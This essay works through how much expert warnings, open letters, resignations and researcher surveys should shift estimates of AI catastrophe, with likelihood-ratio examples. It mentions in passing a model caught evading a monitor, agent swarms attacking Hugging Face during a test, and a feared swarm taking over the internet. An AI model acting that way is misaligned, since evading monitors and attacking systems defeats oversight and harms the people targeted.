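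Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. This means that the observed split among the 35 people who changed their answers is 3,734 times as probable if each had a 29 in 35 chance of going up as it is if each was equally likely to go up or down. The ratio depends only on the direction of each change, so it would be the same if everyone had moved half as far or twice as far, and it doesn't measure the strength of the case the audience heard. For the nine newcomers the ratio is 512 to 1, because all nine went up, which has a 1 in 2⁹ chance of happening if up and down are equally likely.

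The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. If the audience had treated the evening as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3,734, a person who arrived at 50% would have left at 99.97%. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports a 2026 experiment in which some participants read a "Doomsday packet" about AI risk. It found a Bayes factor of 147,324 for a change in how they saw AI's effect on society. Here too, the Bayes factor means that the average answer almost certainly changed, and even a very small change can produce a factor that large if enough people make it consistently.

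The Harvard survey also can't show whether 1.3 was too much or too little. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, the audience had chosen to come, and people who have just heard a persuasive talk may feel some pressure to agree with it. The ranges are also coarse, so someone who went from 59% to 61% counts as having moved 20 points. The newcomers' upward shift doesn't show that they broke Carlsmith's rule, even though they could have guessed from the title that the talk would push them upwards. They all heard the same talk, and if its arguments were better than they had expected, they should all have moved up. To show that audiences update incoherently, someone would have to survey them at many talks, with speakers on both sides, and find that they tend to move towards the speaker's view.

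The experimental results carry over to AI catastrophe only in part. People's tendency to treat evidence as middling in strength should be at least as great where nobody can calculate the right answer, which is a reason to expect them to overrate minor news and underrate the rare item that is truly telling. But this prediction depends on people knowing which way the news points, and with AI that is often disputed. For example, an AI lab that catches its model evading a monitor has found both a fault and a working method for finding faults. Augenblick and colleagues expect people who are unsure of the direction to lean towards not reacting at all. Their curve also describes people looking at playing cards, and nobody knows what counts as an ordinary strength for news about AI, so the figures of 0.88 and 0.76 cannot be used to correct anybody's P(doom).

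The test of total movement applies to more questions because it needs no likelihood ratios. But it needs many independent series of recorded estimates, and a thousand forecasters reacting to the same model release do not provide a thousand independent series. If the pattern from the betting and options markets holds for a question that may take decades to settle, people's estimates of AI catastrophe swing too much from week to week. Carlsmith complains that these estimates leave out developments that everyone can see coming. A forecaster can easily make both mistakes, moving her estimate two points on every headline while still not accounting for the far more capable models she expects within three years.

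## Statements, letters and resignations by experts

Most people who hear an expert warn that AI could cause a catastrophe cannot check the claim themselves, but they can update on the fact that the expert made it publicly. The likelihood ratio of a warning is the probability that the expert would give it if the danger is real, divided by the probability that they would give it if the danger is not real.

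Both probabilities depend on what she comes to believe and on whether she then speaks. Let b₁ be the chance that she becomes worried if the danger is real, and b₀ the chance that she becomes worried if it isn't. Let s be the chance that she speaks out if she is worried, and t the chance that she says the same thing without being worried, perhaps to impress investors or to fit in with colleagues. Then

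likelihood ratio = [b₁s + (1 − b₁)t] / [b₀s + (1 − b₀)t]

Suppose an expert has a 60% chance of being worried if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. If only worried experts would give a warning, the warning is three times as likely when the danger is real, a likelihood ratio of 3, however often worried experts speak up. If a worried expert gives the warning half the time and an unworried one gives it 10% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.9. If both are equally likely to give it, the ratio is 1 and the warning is worthless as evidence.

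People are right to give more weight to a warning when the speaker gave up money or a career to make it, because having to make a large sacrifice deters unworried people more than worried ones. If it cuts s to 5% and t to 0.1%, the ratio rises from 1.9 to 2.8. But the ratio cannot pass 3 however large the sacrifice, because a sacrifice shows only that the speaker is sincere. The weight a sincere opinion deserves depends on b₁/b₀, which reflects how well the speaker can tell a real danger from a false one. In a group where 90% of people become worried if the danger is real and 80% do if it isn't, even the most sincere warning has a ratio of only about 1.1.

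A resignation is weaker evidence to someone who would have heard about whichever employee resigned. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which makes insincerity unlikely. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), thinks the resignation helped bring safety concerns into the mainstream. But few listeners had picked out Coxon in advance. Suppose the leading AI companies employ 26,000 people, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of resigning with a dramatic warning if there is no danger, and twice that chance if there is. For an employee chosen beforehand, a resignation has a likelihood ratio of 2. The chance that at least one of the 26,000 resigns this way is about 93% without the danger and 99.5% with it, a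 ratio of only 1.07. Someone who would have heard about any of these resignations should use the ratio of 1.07 or, better, count such resignations over several years.

A warning is stronger evidence of danger than of catastrophe, since people may deal with the danger in time. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the danger is real, and no chance otherwise. Someone who thinks the danger is 50% likely to be real gives catastrophe a 5% chance. If she then hears a warning that is three times as likely to be made if the danger is real as if it isn't, her probability of danger rises to 75% and her probability of catastrophe to 7.5%. The warning triples her odds that the danger is real but multiplies her odds of catastrophe by only about 1.5.

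### When ten people sign

Suppose ten experts sign a letter, each signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of catastrophe, and a reader starts with a 5% estimate. If the signatures are independent evidence, their ratios multiply to about 58 and her estimate rises to about 75%. If all ten experts rely on one shared argument, and would have signed or not signed together, the letter counts as one piece of evidence and her estimate rises to about 7%. She can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten if she misjudges whether the signatures are independent, even if she judges each signatory correctly.

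In a simple statistical model of the cases in between, each expert's evidence is a noisy reading of the truth, and ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors. It is 0 if they go wrong independently and 1 if they always go wrong together. If the errors follow a normal distribution, n experts who all give the same reading count for as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Independent experts that ten are worth | Posterior from 5%, ten signatories | Posterior from 5%, 1,134 signatories |
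|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 75% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 31% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 14% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 7% | 7% |

If the correlation between signatories' judgments is ρ, any number of signatories counts for at most 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, adding more than 1,000 names to the first ten raises the reader's estimate by only three percentage points. Whether the correlation is 0.1 or 0.3 matters far more than whether the letter has 1,000 or 2,000 signatures.

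Nobody can measure ρ, the correlation between signatories' errors, for a letter about AI, but readers can ask what would change the signatories' minds. If one discovery would lead most of them to withdraw their signatures, such as proof that AI cannot speed up AI research very much, their errors are highly correlated. The correlation is lower if some rely on their own experiments, others on the history of arms races, and others on what they have seen inside different companies. Knowing who formed a view before hearing the others' views also helps. Readers who don't ask these questions will probably count the same evidence more than once, as the participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment did when several reports repeated one signal.

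Even a correlation of zero would not always justify 75%. In the earlier example, the experts could tell only whether the danger was real. Ten independent warnings would make that practically certain, but a real danger carried only a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the reader's estimate should stop at 10%. To justify 75%, the experts would also need independent evidence about whether people will deal with the danger. Judging that takes different expertise from knowing how AI systems work.

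### One sentence in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked for a pause in AI development, and Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support it, according to the FAQ page *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. The May statement named extinction as a risk but asked for no restrictions, so a chief executive could sign it without promising to change anything.

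Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance can call it a global priority as sincerely as someone who gives it 50%. The statement was therefore good evidence that many leading researchers did not consider the risk negligible, but poor evidence of how large they thought it was. It was news to readers who had assumed that only outsiders worried about extinction, but added little for those who had followed Bengio and Hinton that spring.

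Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with the two of them, remained sceptical. In June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies. In the terms used above, they were claiming that t is large. A large t can bring the ratio down to about 1, which leaves a reader at her prior. A motive for exaggeration isn't evidence that the danger is small, and she would need such evidence to go below her prior.

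### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI research may soon be automated, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond human understanding or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow such research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The later signatories could see who had already signed, so their signatures are less independent than the first ones.

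People who signed the same text can disagree widely, as shown by the personal comments in a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on launch day (2026). Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are the most likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, calls building systems smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good.

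The organisers seem to have wanted this breadth. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises them for saying about as much as they could without losing signatories. Nate Soares, whose Harvard talk raised his audience's estimates, complained that the letter's opening, which says only that a good future "is not guaranteed", covers experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation anywhere from 2% to above 90%. This may be too harsh on the letter's candour, but it is a good reason not to infer a signatory's estimate from their signature.

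The people who did not sign are also part of the evidence. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the companies' headcounts on LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% overall. If an employee has a 5% chance of signing when the danger is real and a 3% chance when it isn't, four independent signatures have a combined likelihood ratio of 7.7. But for every four people who signed, 96 did not, and each non-signature has a ratio of about 0.98, which brings the combined ratio for all hundred employees down to 1.04. Non-signatures count for less if most employees had no chance to sign, and Mowshowitz thinks that the organisers concentrated on senior people, who signed at a much higher rate. Even so, counting only the signatures leaves out most of the data. Surveys that approach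 everyone in a field reduce this problem, though people can decline to answer those as well.

A difference in the danger can hardly explain the fivefold gap between Anthropic and Google, since both companies build similar systems and operate in the same world. Anthropic may attract people who were already worried, or its staff may have found it easier to sign once their chief executive had. Anthropic staff supplied 533 of the first 1,134 signatures, nearly half, which means much of the list reflects one workplace.

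The letter made some worried people more hopeful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave more probability to futures in which humanity chooses wisely, and Mowshowitz writes that the letter noticeably raised his hope of survival. Both reactions are coherent, even if the letter is also evidence that the danger is real. Suppose it raises someone's probability that the danger is real from 50% to 60%, but lowers her probability that a real danger ends in catastrophe from 10% to 8%. Her overall estimate of catastrophe falls from 5% to 4.8%.

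### Amodei's essay and the September paper

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the letter on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

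Few people who followed Amodei could have been surprised that he was worried. He had signed the 2023 statement and the July letter, and in January he had published nearly 20,000 words on the potentially catastrophic risks of powerful AI, as The Irish Times reported in *'Humanity needs to wake up' to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). If a reader had given a 90% chance to another such warning that autumn, receiving it could multiply her probability of catastrophe by at most 1.11. The call to slow down was less predictable, since Amodei thinks that pausing "made little sense" in 2023. But he changed his mind partly because researchers can now learn much more from the models if they have extra time, which would be a reason to value a delay even if the danger had not grown.

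The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026) collected reactions to Amodei's plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed him. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, compared the plan to a cartel. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf argues that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. He notes that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Most of this criticism is about who should control a slowdown, so a reader could accept all of Karpf's argument and still keep a high estimate of the danger.

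Later that month, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. An intelligence explosion here means AI systems taking over AI research and compressing years of progress into months or less. According to a summary on the website of GovAI (2026), a research centre, Anthropic had reported that in August AI completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months before. Dong Jing (2026), in *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports the paper's estimate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI research is fully automated and returns to research are like those of the past.

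The signatories, acting in a personal capacity, list loss of human control among the risks, along with pandemics, cyberattacks and dangerous concentrations of power. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they also accept that limits on computing hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* (2026) notes that LeCun did not take part. His absence is hard to weigh without knowing whether anyone invited him.

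The letter, the essay and the paper are far from independent. All three rest largely on the claim that AI is about to accelerate AI research, and much of the evidence for that claim comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Pachocki, Clark and Dawn Song signed the letter and then co-wrote the paper. Guidelight, one of the two nonprofits that helped organise the letter, employs another of the paper's authors. A reader who starts at 5% and gives each document a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should move to 15% if the documents are independent and to 7% if they amount to one argument. Because of these overlaps, the answer is nearer to 7%. She should also avoid counting the attack on Hugging Face twice, as an incident and as Amodei's reason for alarm.

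### How much the warnings should count

One argument for a large update is that the speakers can directly observe things that outsiders cannot. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stage of model training at Anthropic, commented on the July letter that the models do more of the work every month and have greatly increased his team's rate of progress. The signatories also compete with one another, and they asked for tools that could restrain their own employers. Besides signing, OpenAI stopped training its latest model for a little over two weeks. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Some of the worry is also new. According to Dong, Hinton wrote in October that many frontier researchers had only recently come to believe that an intelligence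 explosion might happen soon. A warning from someone who recently changed their mind is usually stronger evidence than one from a lifelong pessimist, who would probably have given it regardless.

Each of these points has limits. Joseph's observation is strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic, but several more things would have to happen before that led to catastrophe. Signing the letter was less risky for most employees than it seems, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Still, 267 people signed anonymously, and some of them may have feared consequences. OpenAI's pause was expensive, but the company was responding to a specific fault that the public already knew about. Recent converts may all have reacted to the same few events.

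The case for updating only a little on experts' statements is that the experts move in the same circles, stand to profit and forecast badly. Karpf calls AI safety "a very small world", and people who choose to work in it have often read the same arguments before seeing any evidence of their own. This is a strong reason not to count each expert as separate evidence, but their statements are still some evidence. A good argument should still count once, however many people it convinces. Meta and Google also employ many people who did not join because of AI risk, so the objection about shared reading applies less to them.

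Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang has suggested that AI companies stress security problems because they plan to sell security products. A general appetite for publicity cannot explain why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, because he already had it in 2023. But commercial circumstances have changed too. Anthropic is now preparing to sell shares to the public and, in Karpf's view, is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Readers cannot easily tell whether these changes explain his shift, so t should be well above zero for him. It is lower for junior engineers with no say in the company's strategy, though many of them own shares.

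Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train them. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the July letter, admits that AI has repeatedly advanced faster than she expected, even after she revised her predictions. Errors like these bring b₁ and b₀ closer together and weaken an expert's testimony. But since experts have both overestimated and underestimated the speed of progress, the errors give no reason to assume that the danger is smaller than the experts think. A poor record of predicting when inventions will arrive is also weak evidence of how well someone judges whether a given system is controllable.

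For someone who already knew about the incidents and the companies' figures, a combined likelihood ratio of between 1.1 and 2 for the warnings of 2026 seems reasonable. That would raise an estimate of 5% to between 5.5% and 9.5%. A ratio of 10 is hard to defend, because many of the same people were already worried in 2023, and because we would also expect these warnings if the danger were real but people dealt with it in time. Someone who had believed that nobody inside the companies was worried can reasonably raise her estimate further, since she has learned the experts' views and their reasons at the same time.

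### Acting without a large update

A warning can matter even if it barely changes a probability. The philosopher Huw Price argues this in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), partly in reply to the *Nature* editorial. He says that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. The managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers at NASA put the risk at about one in 100. Waiting for a warmer day would have been justified even if nobody was confident that the launch would end in disaster.

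Price uses commercial aviation as a crude standard for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight, which he suggests as an upper limit for a technology that might threaten the species. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% is already 10,000 times above that limit, so she should pay attention whether a letter moves her to 0.15% or to 1%. Price concludes that those who want to set the concern aside bear the burden of proof. They must be extremely sure that they are right, and *Nature*'s editors could not have been that sure.

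Price considers the objection that this principle would forbid almost anything, since anyone can invent a disaster and claim it has a tiny probability. He replies that people should rely on experts to identify serious concerns, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This reply works for a reader who gives the experts some credence. It will not persuade someone like Thorstad, whose estimate is one in five million, unless the experts first convince him to raise it, which again raises the question of how much weight their testimony deserves.

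Price's standard also leaves out the downsides of the precaution. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 40 million lives at a 5% risk, 56 million at 7% and 800,000 at 0.1%. Preparing tools for a slowdown, as the July signatories asked, has small enough downsides to be worthwhile at any of these risks. An actual slowdown might delay cures, which matters personally to Amodei because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the delay caused ten million deaths, a slowdown that cut the risk by a tenth would be worthwhile at 5% but not at 0.1%. So Price's argument shows that people should investigate and prepare without waiting for a large update, but the case for measures with serious downsides still depends on how large the risk is.

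A signature on the July letter is weak evidence that the signer has a high P(doom). If a small risk is enough to justify signing, people with low estimates will sign too.

### Asking experts for their evidence

Some participants in online debates about P(doom) propose that experts report their evidence, and how strong they find it, instead of their final probabilities. Suppose two experts, one starting at 50% and the other at 1%, study the same experiment and both give it a likelihood ratio of 3. The first ends at 75% and the second at about 3%. A listener at 5% who hears only the first expert's number and adopts it has in effect given the experiment a ratio of 57. If both experts had reported the ratio, she would have moved to 14% and known that they agreed on the strength of the evidence. She could also have seen that they were describing the same experiment, and counted it only once.

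The proposal has drawbacks. Some expertise consists of impressions that nobody can write down, and an expert who reports only what she can explain will leave those out. Two experts may also disagree about the ratio for reasons as unclear as those behind their final probabilities. Final probabilities also help predict what someone will do, and a very strange one can reveal a mistake. If a neighbour says her house has a 60% chance of burning down this year, it is sensible to mention how rarely houses burn down before asking about the wiring.

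The proposal would improve public letters, though, and some of the July signatories already followed it in their comments. Song cited her own tests, in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he was writing his own code, but now he gives Claude general instructions and it runs the experiments. Readers can ask whether other groups have repeated Song's results, and whether researchers at Google would describe their working day as Cloud does, even though neither comment gives a probability of catastrophe.

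## Surveys that ask for probabilities of catastrophe

After Jacob Coxon's resignation, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative. Survey researchers try to avoid this problem by writing to everyone in a field and asking each person for a probability.

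### Four rounds of the same questions

The most widely quoted numbers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%. It assigned each person one of three questions at random. The first was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI systems is to cause the same outcome. The third was the first question with a limit of 100 years. Everyone also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of very advanced AI, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% on three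 of these four questions and 10% on the other.

The median answer to the question about loss of control was 10%, twice the median for the broader question about AI advances. This is odd, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Each respondent saw only one of the three versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

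*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparable.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. On the general question, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents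 gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

| Survey round | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or similar | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% (the "extremely bad" question) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while respondents gradually move to 10%, then jump to 10% once half the sample answers 10% or higher. The mean answer to the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The odds implied by the mean rose about 16%, while those implied by the median more than doubled.

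### Who answers

With a response rate of 10% or 15%, the people who didn't reply could change the result. Suppose a quarter of the respondents in 2023 gave a probability of 1% or less. For the median of everyone invited to be that low, 54% of the people who didn't reply would have to hold the same view, more than twice the share among respondents. That's possible, but only if people's opinions were strongly linked to their willingness to respond.

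AI Impacts looked for such a link and found little evidence of one. Its invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median was also 5%. This last result is the most convincing, because people who have hardly considered a danger are unlikely to answer a survey to warn others about it. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that sceptics refused to take part because they dislike such surveys, though AI Impacts thinks there are few of them.

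The sample probably also underrepresents staff at the companies building the most powerful systems, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

Some people also object to giving any number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put it between 60% and 80%, others called it low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. A median leaves out this third group, so it can make a field look better informed than its members think it is.

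### Concern that is not a probability

Critics of AI Impacts say that its survey questions prompt respondents to think of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes this objection to the 2023 survey. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the results as very different from the headlines. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

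The two results are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which she may consider nearly certain. In AI Impacts' 2024 data, 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 43% to 46% said the same of scenarios in which powerful AI has the wrong goals or causes a catastrophe. Answers to the open-ended question are therefore poor evidence that researchers assign extinction a low probability. They are better evidence that many researchers rarely think about extinction, which might make a reader trust their probabilities less.

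Field (2025) surveyed 111 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He had emailed 1,090, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, rather than giving probabilities, and said how well they knew certain concepts. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as self-preservation. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

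Field found that people who knew the safety concepts were more worried, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15% thought that humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. If he is right, a reader could give sceptical researchers' answers less weight. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than reading making them worried. About a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety, mostly fellows of a programme that Field contacted directly, and their answers would produce some correlation even if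 reading changed nobody's mind.

Field also ran a small experiment within his survey. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for the same ratings again. Opinions barely changed, and he found no significant difference between the texts. Only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 per text, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. A five-minute excerpt is also a weak test of what a year of reading might do. In AI Impacts' much larger sample, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who had not, which also suggests that familiarity explains little.

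### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, tried to get people who disagreed to persuade one another. Its organisers asked superforecasters and specialists in various threats to humanity for probabilities, and rewarded them for sharing their best arguments over four months. The median forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, so the experts' odds were about eight times as high.

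They disagreed less about milder outcomes. In 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, gives the forecasts for all causes combined. The experts put extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%. For the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%, which differ by a factor of only 2.5 in odds. So part of the disagreement about extinction concerns whether a very bad disaster would kill everyone. (Karger later gives 6% and 1% from memory as the AI figures, so people quoting the tournament can easily mix up the two.)

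Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They argue that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians methodically weighing evidence about the distant future. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians with the same prior must agree once their estimates are common knowledge, because each would treat the other's estimate as evidence. Karger and colleagues think that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when no result would embarrass them in their lifetimes.

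They offer two findings in support. The participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where they could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. Someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in the 2050s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2030 and alarming ones for 2100, so the first finding is weaker than it looks. The second is harder to dismiss, because it suggests these participants didn't realise how unusual their views were.

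Neither finding shows why the superforecasters didn't move. Perhaps both sides had already heard most of the arguments, in which case Bayes' rule would have required little movement. Aumann's theorem also doesn't apply to people with different priors, and these people seem to have had very different ones. But each group did learn that many capable people still disagreed with it after long discussion. If each had given the other's opinion as much weight as its own, both would have ended at between 1% and 2%, but they evidently gave it almost no weight.

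In 2023 Karger and others repeated the exercise with 22 people who disagreed even more, and again the two sides hardly converged.

### How the question changes the answer

The largest wording effect comes from an experiment that the tournament's organisers ran on members of the public. They gave some people examples of unlikely events with their estimated probabilities, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". This group's answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Six orders of magnitude below 5% is one in 20 million.

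The organisers changed the examples and the answer format together, so either could have caused the drop. An example of one in 300,000 may pull answers down, just as a percentage scale pushes them up, so the result doesn't show that people who say 5% really mean one in 20 million. The experiment suggests that many people had no settled probability in mind. Karger says in the interview that nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

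AI Impacts doubts that the effect would carry over to its own survey. A researcher whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who thinks she has to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were attempts to express a tiny number. And if careful thought led people towards the lower figures, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should give lower answers, but they don't. These are good reasons to think the typical researcher's estimate is well above one in a million, but they don't justify trusting the difference between 2% and 5%. AI Impacts itself says experts' answers are inconsistent and should be treated as rough estimates.

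The same respondents are inconsistent about dates, a subject closer to their expertise. In 2024 their forecasts implied a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Differences in definition may explain some of the 56-year gap, but according to Portfolio the survey's authors don't know why it is so large.

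The definition of catastrophe makes even more difference. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, as did a million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked another panel in May and June 2026 about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The figures for 2100 were 2% and 10%.

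The last two figures are more useful than a single median because they show how much the experts think a particular piece of news should change the estimate. Moving from the slow scenario to the rapid one multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 5.4. A reader who rejects both 2% and 10% can still consider whether she agrees with that factor.

### Combining a survey with one's own estimate

Suppose a reader who gives AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance learns that the median AI researcher gives it 5%. AI Impacts' general question has no time limit and includes permanent disempowerment, so assume the same of her estimate.

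She can't treat the 5% as a likelihood ratio and multiply her odds by it. The 5% is a median opinion, and whether it should raise or lower a reader's estimate depends on what that estimate is. It should raise her estimate of 0.1% and lower someone else's estimate of 50%. The survey does in principle have a likelihood ratio, but to calculate it she would need to know how researchers' opinions differ between worlds with and without a coming catastrophe, and nobody has the observations to determine that. The usual substitute is to average the survey's number with her own.

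If she weights both numbers equally, her estimate is about 2.6% when she averages the probabilities and about 0.7% when she averages the log-odds. The table gives her estimate for other weights and, in brackets, the likelihood ratio that would have moved her equally far.

| Weight on the survey | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
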